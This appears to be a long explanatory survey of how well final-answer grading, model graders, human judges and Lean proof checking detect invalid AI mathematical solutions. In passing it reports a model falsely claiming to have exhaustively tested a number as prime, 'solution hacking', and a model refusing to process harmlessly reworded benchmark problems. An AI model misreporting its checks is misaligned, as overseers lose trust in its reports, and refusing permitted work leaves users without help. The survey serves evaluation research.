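For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had twelve PhD students write two slightly edited versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. Both versions have different answers from the original problem. The original method still works on the simple version, but the hard version was designed to make it fail with barely any change in wording.

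One original problem asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, are sitting in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still be consecutive, but now with the second presenter in the middle, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 trials. In 30% of its wrong answers, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

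OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each model and estimate that memorized methods or conditions caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's. These estimates are very rough, since the percentages represent only eight and five errors.

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE of Thinking*, tested newer models on 115 of the problems.

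| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 94% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 90% | 76% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 92% | 95% | 71% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 97% | 94% | 76% |

The hard versions need more mathematics, so a solver with a valid solution to the original may still fail them. These drops therefore don't show what share of the original answers came from shortcuts. Song and colleagues also found that models didn't simply repeat themselves. They labeled the steps of each solution by type, such as working backward or splitting into cases, and compared the mix of types between versions. In all six models they tested, the mix changed more for the hard versions than for the simple ones. Some solutions could still have reused the old method, and a harder problem might change the mix anyway.

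For stronger models, the evidence comes mainly from changes of wording. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, first published in April 2026, applies 13 kinds of textual change to AIME problems. It reports average drops of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% for the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to process the altered text. The small drops show that GPT-5.4 and Gemini don't depend much on the exact wording. They are weaker evidence against shortcuts, because a shortcut that works on the original problem still works on the altered one.

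### Theorem variants that must all be judged correctly

On a proof problem, an examiner can ask whether the statement is true. *DeepTheorem* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a theorem and on variants that follow from it or contradict it. If the theorem concludes that x > 1, one variant might conclude that x > 0, which must also be true, and another that x < 1, which must be false. A model passes only if it judges the original and every variant correctly.

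The published chance levels are 17.4% for the FIMO collection, 11.2% for the Harvard-MIT contest and 15.4% for the Putnam competition. A solver that tossed a coin for each statement would score about the same, because a theorem has roughly three statements on average, including the original.

Tossing a coin for each statement is too weak a comparison, however, because the correct verdicts are logically linked. A solver that tossed a coin once to choose a view of the theorem, then judged every statement by that view, would pass half the time regardless of the number of variants. It could do better by testing a few numerical examples. If x came out at about 3 each time, it would accept x > 1 and x > 0 and reject x < 1 without a proof.

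The best of the tested models, o3-mini, had an average pass rate of 68.3% across the three sets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 59.8%. GPT-4o also marked the quality of the written proofs, and the marks averaged 65.4% for o3-mini and 54.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained by rewarding correct verdicts had a pass rate of 47.2% and an average mark of 34.0%. A quality mark isn't the share of valid proofs, so the gap between a model's pass rate and its average mark isn't its false positive rate.

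One of the small model's solutions, which the paper calls "a clear and correct disproof", is a false positive. P is a polynomial of degree n > 1 with integer coefficients, and Q applies P k times. The model had to prove or disprove that more than n integers satisfy Q(x) = x. It correctly answered "disproved", but its argument relies on the claim that P has at most n integer preperiodic points, which are integers that eventually enter a cycle when P is applied repeatedly. That claim is false for P(x) = x² − 2, which has degree 2 but five such integers: −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Testing the model on the variant that at most n integers satisfy Q(x) = x wouldn't expose the error, because the same false claim would lead to the right verdict there too.

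### Agreement when the correct answer is unknown

In all these designs, the examiner knows the correct answers. When people have no reference answer, they also ask a model the same question several times and trust the most common answer, a method called self-consistency or majority voting. People who use it assume that correct attempts will give the same answer and that wrong ones will give different answers.

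Suppose that a solver is right with probability a on each attempt, and that two wrong answers coincide with probability C. If two independent attempts agree, the chance that they are right is

a² / (a² + (1 − a)²C).

When a is 0.5, this is 99.9% if wrong answers are spread evenly over about a thousand values (C = 0.001), but 67% if half of all pairs of wrong answers match (C = 0.5).

Agreement is even weaker evidence when the solver is reliably right on some problems and reliably wrong on others. Suppose a model always answers 80% of problems correctly and, on each of the rest, gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked. Its answers match on every problem, so even a hundred matching answers leave the chance of being right at 80%. Repeating the question reproduces whatever misreading or shortcut caused the first error.

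### How often wrong answers coincide

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured C for eight open-weight models, which answered 1,171 problems eight times each. The measure, called the collision index, is the share of pairs of wrong answers to a problem that are the same. If n attempts are wrong and nₐ of them give the answer a, it is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

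For example, if the wrong answers are 12, 12, 12, 7 and 9, then 3 of the 10 pairs match and C is 0.3.

Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can answer with or without writing out long reasoning first. Turning reasoning on raised the collision index in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of problems), by a median of 0.133. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's index rose from 0.379 to 0.509.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the problems they still got wrong might have been ones with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where the model made at least two errors in both modes. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124. Many of the individual differences are too uncertain to be good evidence on their own, so the evidence comes mainly from the fact that all nine were increases. The study tested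 only two models from one family, so it is also unclear how general the effect is.

Wrong answers often matched even without reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, the index would be 0.33 if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Qwen3-8B's index was 0.65 without reasoning and 0.77 with it.

Voting is still useful when models reason. Reasoning cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were correct from 37% to 14%, so there were fewer errors for voting to correct. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both the reasoning and non-reasoning models. But agreement became slightly worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, agreement's score fell from 0.952 to 0.918 when reasoning was on, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

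### The guessing ceiling

Lucky guesses limit how well agreement, or any other sign of confidence, can do on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi calculates this limit with the know-or-guess model, in which a solver with accuracy a and guess rate c knows a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers. A perfect signal would rank every known answer above every wrong one, but could only rank a lucky guess against a wrong one by chance. Its separation score would therefore be at most

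K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a).

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, and c is 0.25 on that benchmark. This makes K about 0.18, so 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and the ceiling is 0.735. Its agreement score was 0.605, which looks less poor against 0.735 than against 1.

The 53% figure assumes that guesses are uniform, but the study's collision index is a reason to doubt that. Gemma's wrong answers coincided 62% of the time on these questions, almost twice the rate expected if they were spread evenly. If attractive wrong options often misled the model, it could answer more of the questions without guessing than the calculation implies, and the true ceiling is higher.

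### Agreement between different models

Asking several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *FormInv* (2026) tests models on reworded theorems, 94.2% of which are true, so models that mostly answer "true" will agree with one another whether or not they can prove anything. In a small trial with five false statements, several models accepted the same false claim, that two sets A and B are equal whenever A ∩ B = A. A counterexample is A = {1} and B = {1, 2}.

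## How reliable checks of the reasoning are

A person, a model or a proof-checking program can examine the reasoning itself. Such a process check also makes mistakes, so its result is a second piece of evidence with its own likelihood ratio. For a pass, this ratio is the share of valid solutions that pass divided by the share of invalid solutions that pass.

Approval from a grader who accepts 90% of valid solutions and 15% of invalid ones has a likelihood ratio of 6. A correct answer with β = 0.05 has a ratio of 20, so it is better evidence than the grader's approval. The grader's approval is better evidence on problems like those of Guo and colleagues, where β was 0.67 and a correct answer had a ratio of only 1.5.

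If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 120. For the solver who validly solves 2% of problems, a correct answer alone gives a 29% chance of a valid solution, the grader's approval alone gives 11%, and the two together give 71%.

This grader rejects 10% of valid solutions and 85% of invalid ones, so a rejection divides the odds that a solution is valid by 8.5.

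### Human graders

Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, and their 90.4% agreement is the basis for the estimate that each was wrong about 5% of the time. If each judge is wrong with probability e, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.904.

Solving this for e gives the 5%. If a judge is equally likely to pass an invalid proof and to fail a valid one, the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, about the same as for a correct answer with β = 0.05.

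The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the judges' errors are independent. The judges disagreed on 9.6% of the proofs, and one of them was wrong each time, which contributes 4.8% to their average error rate. The rest of the error rate comes from proofs that both judges got wrong, which double-grading can't detect. If their errors were independent, both were wrong on only about 0.3% of the proofs. But if both had overlooked the same flaw in 5% of the proofs, they could still have agreed on 90.4%, but each would have been wrong about 10% of the time, and the ratio would have been about 9.

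Judges may have made some of the same mistakes, because for most of the project they saw a model's summary of possible problems with each proof. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the summaries didn't significantly change how often the judges agreed with the model's verdicts. This suggests the summaries didn't strongly bias judges toward those verdicts, but two judges could still have missed the same error because the summary left it out.

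Experts agree less when they have to give marks. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two annotators each give 48 of these solutions a mark out of 7. The two marks were the same for 58% of the solutions and within one point of each other for 85%.

### Model graders

Dekoninck and colleagues also tested models as graders on 293 proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human verdict on 85.4% of them in a single pass and on 88.1% by majority vote over five passes. OpenAI's o4-mini matched it on 83.8% in a single pass. The older GPT-4.1 matched it on 61.4%, not far above the 53.2% for near-random guessing.

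These figures slightly understate the models' accuracy because some of the human verdicts were wrong. If 5% were wrong, independently of the models' errors, Gemini's true accuracy was about 89% in a single pass and 92% by majority vote, compared with 95% for a human judge.

Models were usually worse at grading their own proofs than those of other models. o3 graded 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of those by three other models. One likely reason is that steps a model found convincing while writing a proof still seem convincing to it during grading.

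Harder proofs give much lower ratios. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts with PhD-level training label 888 proofs written by models. The problems ranged from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. The last two columns of this table are derived from the published rates.

| Grader | Accepts valid proofs | Rejects invalid proofs | Acceptance multiplies odds by | Rejection divides odds by |
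|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 1.6 | 10.5 |

Claude accepts most invalid proofs, so its approval is weak evidence that a proof is valid, but its rejections are the strongest evidence in the table. GPT-5.5 is stricter, and 94 of its 95 wrongful rejections were for harmless things such as conventional omissions. The best grader therefore depends on whether a user is more worried about accepting invalid proofs or rejecting valid ones.

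The ratios would probably be higher on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which repeated checks by a model had given conflicting verdicts and discarded those that were easy to judge.

A grader can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. When the grader's explanation also had to match the experts' analysis, GPT-5.5's success rate on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. GPT-5.5 therefore gave an incorrect or incomplete explanation of the proof's errors in about a quarter of its correct rejections.

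### Using several graders

Kong and colleagues trained a verifier, ran it eight times on each proof, and accepted the proof only if it passed every time. On 94 held-out proofs, this lowered the share of invalid proofs accepted from 23% to 15%, and the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. The ratio of the valid share to the invalid share rose from 3.5 to 5.3.

If the eight checks had been independent, the verifier would have accepted only 19% of valid proofs and fewer than one in 100,000 invalid proofs. The actual acceptance rates changed far less, so the checks mostly gave the same result on each proof, whether that result was right or wrong.

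Different models can make the same mistakes too. In the jury model from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), if each of three judges is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time when their votes are uncorrelated, but only 81.6% of the time when the correlation is 0.5.

High agreement between graders doesn't prove that they are reliable. Two graders who each accept 90% of solutions at random will agree 82% of the time. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models audit 105 arguments that an automated step-by-step check had already certified. The auditors accepted about 89% to 94% of the arguments, but the Cohen's kappa between them was almost exactly zero, so they agreed no more often than chance would predict.

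A stronger auditor, which didn't see the answer key, accepted only 61.0% to 67.6% of the 105 certified arguments, depending on how the team combined its verdicts. The final answers matched the key in 87.6% of them, and the auditor rejected 25 arguments with correct answers. Some of these rejections may have been mistakes, since the auditor saw an abridged version of the arguments and no person read them.

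### The error rates of a shortcut judge

Ren and colleagues used a panel of three models to find solution hacking, and experts labeled some of the same solutions, which gives the panel's error rates. The panel missed 40 of 103 confirmed hacks (39%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (17%). Because it passed 83% of clean solutions and 39% of hacks, a "clean" verdict multiplies the odds that a solution is clean by about 2.1. A "hacked" verdict is stronger evidence, multiplying the odds of a hack by about 3.6.

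Based on the published hack rates and the share of hacks the panel caught, the ratio for a "clean" verdict is about 3.5 in mathematics, 2.2 in physics and 1.3 in chemistry. According to Ren and colleagues, most of the remaining errors in physics and chemistry occurred because the judges could not redo the work, such as computing the composition of rival compounds.

A judge can mistake the appearance of checking for real checking, as happened with one of the missed hacks. A model claimed to have tested a number exhaustively and found it prime. An early version of the judge, which used a single model, accepted the claim without testing it. An expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867.

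The experts' labels aren't perfect either, since only one expert labeled each solution. About 3% of the problems were defective, with a wrong reference answer or impossible conditions, and two of these caused false alarms. Some models looked evasive only because the problem had no solution.

### Formal proof checking

Programs such as Lean check proofs written in a formal language, in which every step must follow from stated axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. Lean's kernel, which does the checking, isn't affected by how persuasive a proof sounds, so it avoids the main weakness of human and model graders.

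A proof can pass Lean's check and still be incomplete or rely on a false axiom. Lean lets users postpone part of a proof by writing "sorry", and a theorem can appear proved even though an earlier result it uses contains "sorry". Users can also add their own axioms, including false ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends listing the axioms a proof relies on and confirming that only Lean's three standard ones appear.

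It recommends a stricter procedure for proofs that might be designed to deceive, and it counts unreviewed AI proofs among them. Someone trustworthy first writes the theorem in a separate file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, confirms that it proves exactly that theorem, and can have several independently written kernels check it. A false result could then pass only if there were a flaw in Lean's logic, in the tool, in the isolation, or in every kernel at once.

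None of this shows that the formal theorem means what its author intended. Suppose a problem concerns real numbers x strictly between 0 and 1, but the translator declares x to be an integer. No such integer exists, so the assumptions are contradictory and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. A translation can also be true but too weak. In the earlier inequality problem, the sum is never less than 3/2, so a proof that it is at least 1 is correct but doesn't identify the largest constant. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that users can also confuse stating a result with proving it.

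The likelihood ratio of a formal check therefore depends mainly on the translation. If translation errors let through 2% of invalid solutions, the ratio can't exceed 50, however reliable the kernel is. A person has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, but this is usually much less work than reading the whole proof.

Lean also checks the formal proof rather than the written solution. Whoever translates the solution may fill a gap or repair an error. If the proof then passes Lean's check, the answer is right, but the original solution may not have been valid.

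A failure to produce a formal proof can be very weak evidence against a solution. In June 2025, the best formal prover solved less than 8% of PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate contest problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid ordinary proofs for almost 83% of a sample from it. Most valid solutions at that time would therefore have had no matching formal proof.

### When the two ratios can't be multiplied

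The product of 120 assumes that the grader is as likely to accept an invalid solution with a correct answer as any other invalid solution. In general, if there are no slips, the combined ratio is

(1/β) × (share of valid solutions accepted) / (share of false positives accepted).

This formula uses the grader's acceptance rate for invalid solutions with correct answers, which can differ from the rate for all invalid solutions. Suppose that 1,000 solutions are invalid and, with β = 0.05, 50 of them have the correct answer. A grader who accepts 25 of those 50 and 125 of the other 950 accepts 15% of invalid solutions overall. But once the answer is known to be correct, the grader's ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the combined ratio is 36 instead of 120. For the solver who validly solves 2% of problems, the chance of a valid solution is then 42% instead of 71%.

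Even an unbiased grader can miss a flaw that leaves the answer intact, because such flaws are often hard to see. If a solver finds the only solution to an equation but never proves that there are no others, every written line may be true. A wrong answer gives the grader another way to notice a problem, for example by substituting the answer into the equation.

The dependence can also make a grader's approval stronger evidence. If most false positives are guesses with almost no reasoning, a grader will reject them more easily than long derivations with one arithmetic mistake. A grader who accepted only 5% of the false positives would have a ratio of 18, and the combined ratio would be 360.

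### Graders swayed by a correct answer

Models may also grade a solution more leniently because its answer is correct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this among judges' biases as "fallacy oversight".

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built 1,001 test cases to measure it. They started with correct solutions to school and contest problems and introduced flaws in four ways, keeping the final answer:

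- They removed a needed fact from the question, so that the solution relied on information that was no longer given.
- They shuffled the steps.
- They deleted an essential step.
- They had a model write a circular argument that simply asserted the answer.

Graders gave each solution a mark from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as acceptance. For comparison, the team used the original valid solutions and another set with flawed reasoning and wrong answers. The models accepted between 90.5% and 96.6% of the valid solutions, so the ranges in the last column are narrow.

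| Grader | Accepts flawed solutions with correct answers | Ratio when the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6% | 5.5–5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 4.3–4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.3% | 2.0–2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 48.4% | 1.9–2.0 |
| o1 | 74.8% | 1.2–1.3 |

None of the models accepted more than 2.6% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, so the ratio for those solutions was at least 35. A test that mixed flawed solutions with correct answers and flawed solutions with wrong answers could make GPT-5 look like an excellent grader, although its approval is weak evidence that a solution is valid once the answer is known to be correct.

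The team also tested 195 American adults on an easier subset. They accepted 83.1% of valid solutions, 25.5% of flawed ones with correct answers and 19.7% of flawed ones with wrong answers. The ratio of their acceptance rate for valid solutions to that for flawed ones fell only from 4.2 to 3.3 when the flawed solution had a correct answer. The adults were worse than the models at spotting wrong answers, but a correct answer affected their judgment much less.

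Some of the models' apparent mistakes are disagreements about which steps a solution must write out. In one case, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution notes that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the distance between stops as 25 miles without writing 40 − 15. Many teachers would accept this, but the grading instructions treated such gaps as flaws. People did little better than chance when judging solutions with deleted steps.

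In another case, the researchers seem to have been wrong to call a solution circular. The problem has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution uses invented jargon, but it states that 20 is the only number of trucks that, added to its double, makes 60. This is a guess followed by a complete check, so the model that gave it full marks had good reason to do so.

The strongest evidence that the final answer itself affects a model's verdict comes from experiments that changed only the answer. Researchers took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer. The models reversed their verdicts in 50.5% to 87.3% of cases. Changing only the model's internal representation of the answer had a similar effect.

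This shows that the final answer affects the grader's verdict, but not necessarily that the grader is biased. The altered answer is an error, so even a fair but lenient grader would reject the new version. The evidence of bias would be better if the models now objected to the original flaw. The team reports that the models' written reasoning shifted sharply toward rejecting flawed steps, but the labels don't clearly distinguish objections to the old flaw from objections to the new wrong answer.

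For anyone using these graders, the exact mechanism matters less than how often they accept flawed solutions with correct answers, which the experiment measured directly. However, the flaws were artificial, and the rates could differ for mistakes that models make naturally.

Even models trained specifically to check steps can miss flaws when the final answer is correct. Sun and colleagues tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution. One with 7 billion parameters accepted 79.3% of valid solutions, 6.2% of flawed ones with wrong answers and 32.2% of flawed ones with correct answers. It was therefore about 13 times as likely to accept a valid solution as a flawed one with a wrong answer, but only about 2.5 times as likely when the flawed one had a correct answer.

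A possible cause is the way developers label the training data. They often have a model continue from a step many times, and score the step by how often the continuations reach the correct answer. A strong model can work around a gap or an error, so a bad step may get a high score. A process check trained on these scores then has some of the same weakness as final-answer grading.

### Hiding the reference answer

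An obvious precaution is not to tell the grader whether the answer is correct. The panel in Ren's study, for example, never saw the reference answer.

This helps less than it might seem, because a capable model can work out the answer itself. All the models Sun and colleagues tested solved at least 94.7% of the problems. When grading, they often solved the problem first and then compared answers. Deleting the solution's final line wouldn't prevent this, since the remaining steps usually reveal its answer.

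For a proof problem, the conclusion is part of the question and can't be hidden. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes an algebra problem that required a proof of a false statement. Human graders gave the attempts zero, but model judges rewarded them.

Hiding the reference can also make grading less accurate. Ospanov and colleagues compared models that had a reference solution and marking scheme with models that had neither. They measured agreement with experts on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and larger disagreements count more. The best score was below 0.70 with the material and 0.53 without it. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. Removing the material lowered agreement by only 0.06 on average, and some small models did better without it because they couldn't follow it.

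A possible compromise is to give the grader the marking scheme but not the answer, although many schemes reveal the answer. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* found that a missing reference does the most harm on problems the grader can't fully solve. Those are also the problems where hiding the answer could reduce bias, since the grader can find the answer to easier ones anyway.

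## When the final answer is enough and when the reasoning must be checked

Whether a grader needs to read the reasoning depends first on what the problem asks for. Suppose the task is to disprove the claim that four positive fifth powers never add up to a fifth power, and a solver answers 27, 84, 110, 133 and 144. The fifth powers of the first four numbers add up to 61,917,364,224, which equals 144⁵, so the claim is false. The answer and this check together are a complete proof no matter how the solver found the numbers, so β is effectively zero.

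If the claim had been true, no list of numbers could have proved it. Many problems have one part that anyone can check from the answer and another that requires a proof.

| The problem asks for | What checking the answer itself can prove | What only the reasoning can prove |
|---|---|---|
| A factorization, a construction or a counterexample | That it is right | Nothing further |
| A maximum or minimum | That some example reaches the value | That no example does better |
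| All solutions of an equation | That the listed solutions work | That there are no others |
| Yes or no | Nothing | Everything, unless an example settles it |

In every row, the grader can use a reference answer to check the value, but not to check whether the solver had the part in the last column.

### A maximum that is easy to reach

Suppose the task is to choose as many whole numbers as possible from 1 to 100 so that none of them divides another. The numbers from 51 to 100 work, because twice any of them is more than 100. There are 50 of them, and 50 is the correct answer.

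So far the solver has shown only that the maximum is at least 50. Adding any smaller number to this set breaks the rule, but that doesn't prove 50 is the maximum, because a completely different set could be larger.

To rule that out, we can write each number as an odd number times a power of 2, such as 88 = 11 × 8. There are 50 odd numbers below 100, so this sorts the numbers into 50 lists, one for each odd number. The first list is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, the second is 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, 96, and the last contains only 99. Within a list, each number divides all the later ones. A permitted set can therefore include at most one number from each list, so it has at most 50 numbers.

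An examiner who wants a program to mark answers could ask for the 50 lists as well as the set. The program can check both, and together they prove that the maximum is 50. Many other maximum problems have no such short certificate, so someone has to read the proof.

### Benchmarks that ask for checkable objects

FrontierMath: Open Problems is a benchmark of unsolved research problems whose solutions a program can check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that this allows testing at scale without people reading each proof. One problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form a group called M23. According to Epoch AI's announcement of the pilot version, a program can quickly check a proposed polynomial, but no known technique can find one.

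Some problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number. No program can test every case, so the solver submits an algorithm, and a checking program runs it on numbers too large for a brute-force search. Passing is strong evidence but not a proof. An algorithm that failed on one number in ten would pass 20 randomly chosen tests 12% of the time, and one that failed only on numbers beyond the tested range would always pass.

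The benchmark's programs can confirm an object that a model finds, but not a proof that no such object exists. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that the programs could accept. Restricting the benchmark to answers that a program can check also favors combinatorics and number theory over work that builds new theories.

A solver can also pass the check without having the insight the problem was meant to require. The pilot announcement warns that a company could find an object by running a search on a supercomputer for a month, which would reveal less about the model's mathematical ability.

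*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) grades proofs and constructions separately. It has 100 olympiad combinatorics problems, half of which require an explicit construction as well as a proof. A language model marks the proof 0, 1, 6 or 7 out of 7, and a program tests the construction. If the construction fails, a high mark for the proof goes down.

Problem 6 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares to leave exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. The answer is 2,112. A full solution needs both an arrangement of 2,112 tiles, which a program can check, and a proof that fewer tiles won't work, which is hard. None of the ten models solved the problem.

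All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Valid constructions | Proof mark, construction problems | Combined mark, construction problems | Proof mark, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0 | 72.3 | 68.4 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.0 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 56.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.0 | 66.3 | 63.4 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 40.5 | 24.9 | 22.7 | 17.9 |

A benchmark that tested only the objects would have given the first three models the same score. On the problems that needed only a proof, their scores differed by up to 19 points. Some of that difference may come from the content of the problems, since the two sets of problems are different.

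Qwen often found a valid object without a full proof. Even if all its proof marks on the construction problems came from solutions with valid objects, those solutions' proofs would have earned only about 61% of the available marks. GPT-5.5 sometimes received a high proof mark for a solution whose object failed. The drop from 72.3 to 68.4 means this happened in at least 8 of its 200 solutions. Zhang and colleagues read such cases and often found a hidden gap, such as claiming that an object exists without describing it. The program therefore caught some errors that the grader had missed, although it also rejects valid objects in the wrong format.

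### What the grade is for

The same false positive can be harmless for one purpose and costly for another.

People who compare models mostly care about how the models rank. If a model's final-answer accuracy is a and its false positive rate is f, it validly solves a share a(1 − f) of the problems, ignoring slips. Suppose that model A answers 80% correctly and model B 75%. If f is 20% for both, they validly solve 64% and 60%, so final-answer accuracy ranks them correctly. But if f is 30% for A and 10% for B, they validly solve 56% and 67.5%, which puts B ahead. With B's rate at 10%, A is ahead only if its own rate is below about 15.6%. A five-point lead in accuracy is therefore reliable only if the two rates are similar, and the estimates for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Open Proof Corpus show that these rates can differ widely.

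The models also stay in the same order if they have the same β, although the weaker model then has the higher false positive rate. But the gap between them shrinks. With a β of 0.5, models that validly solve 50% and 40% of the problems score 75% and 70%.

Someone who wants to estimate a model's ability needs the share of valid solutions itself, which graders can estimate by reading a sample. Suppose a model scores 70%, and graders read 100 randomly chosen correct answers and find 20 false positives. The estimated share of valid solutions is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, with a sampling margin of error of about 5 or 6 points. The grading takes the same work whether the test has 500 problems or 5,000.

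Developers who select solutions as training data can be strict, because they can usually generate more. Suppose they have 10,000 solutions with correct answers, but 3,000 of those solutions are invalid. A grader who accepts 80% of the valid solutions and 20% of the invalid ones leaves 5,600 valid and 600 invalid solutions. This reduces the invalid share from 30% to about 10%, but it also discards 1,400 valid solutions. That loss does more harm if the grader tends to reject unusual methods, since the model would then train on fewer of them.

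Anyone who relies on a single new result usually has no reference answer, because someone who already knew the answer wouldn't need the result, so they can't use final-answer grading. They have to check either the answer itself, if it is a kind that can be checked directly, or the reasoning.

In teaching, the teacher wants to improve the pupil's working. A pupil who cancels the 6s in 16/64, which correctly gives 1/4, and gets a tick is led to believe that the method is sound. Reading one line of working would prevent this. Marking only the answers does less harm in a long exercise, where the method would soon fail on another fraction, provided that the pupil then finds out why.

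### A rule for when to check

Let C be the cost of accepting an invalid solution and K the cost of checking the reasoning. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − P(valid | correct)) × C > K.

The left side is the loss to expect from accepting the solution unread. The rule assumes that the check always gives the right verdict.

On a 500-item benchmark, one false positive raises the score by 0.2 points. If that error costs the user $2 in worse decisions and P(valid | correct) is 0.95, the expected loss from accepting a correct answer unchecked is 10 cents. Paying an expert $50 to read the solution would not be worthwhile even if the solution were certain to be invalid, but a perfect automatic check for 2 cents would be worth buying. Paying an expert to read a sample of solutions can still make sense, because the results can be used to correct the score for the whole test.

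Real checks make mistakes. Suppose that a check catches a share r of the false positives but also rejects a share w of the valid solutions, and that each wrongful rejection costs D. The rule becomes

(1 − P) × r × C > K + P × w × D,

where P is short for P(valid | correct). Take the same benchmark, with r = 0.5, w = 0.1 and D = $2. Among 1,000 correct answers, the check would remove 25 of the 50 false positives and 95 of the 950 valid solutions. The score would be less accurate even if the check were free. If only half the correct answers were valid, the same check would remove 250 false positives and 50 valid solutions, a clear improvement.

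For a research claim without a reference answer, P is the probability that the proof is valid given everything the reader knows. If a team would lose $50,000 of work by building on a bad proof, and a careful review costs $2,000, review is worthwhile when the chance of an invalid proof, 1 − P, is above 4%.

In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others. The withdrawals come to 0.8% of the problems, which is below the threshold, and withdrawals and repairs together come to 4.6%, which is just above it. Both are early counts, so the true rates could be considerably higher. A gap that its author can repair harms a reader much less than a proof that fails, and Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

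A formal proof can make checking much easier. One 199-page paper in the release proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement in Lean is nine lines and uses the standard library's own definition of the function, so there is little to compare with the intended claim.

Automatic checks of ordinary text are getting cheaper too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well language models find errors in policy evaluation papers. The lowest price for catching half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. If prices fell as fast for mathematics, a $1 check would come to cost about a cent, and many more items would be worth checking. But a lower price doesn't prevent wrongful rejections, so checking a solver that is nearly always right could still do harm.

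### Grading answers or grading proofs

The arguments for answer-only benchmarks are scale and objectivity. A program can mark hundreds of problems for every new model, persuasive writing doesn't affect its marks, and its only mistakes come from faulty reference answers and misread responses. Epoch AI's pilot announcement adds that evaluating research papers is laborious and error-prone even when people do it.

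The case for grading proofs is that most research questions don't have numerical answers. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set ten questions from their own research whose answers had never appeared online. They wanted questions typical of mathematicians' work, and the answers to those are proofs, which people have to grade. They contrast these with FrontierMath's questions, whose answers a program can grade.

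The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and Harvard FAS reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, in which about 30 experts graded 39 solutions from four AI systems without knowing which system had written them. Each solution had two or three referees.

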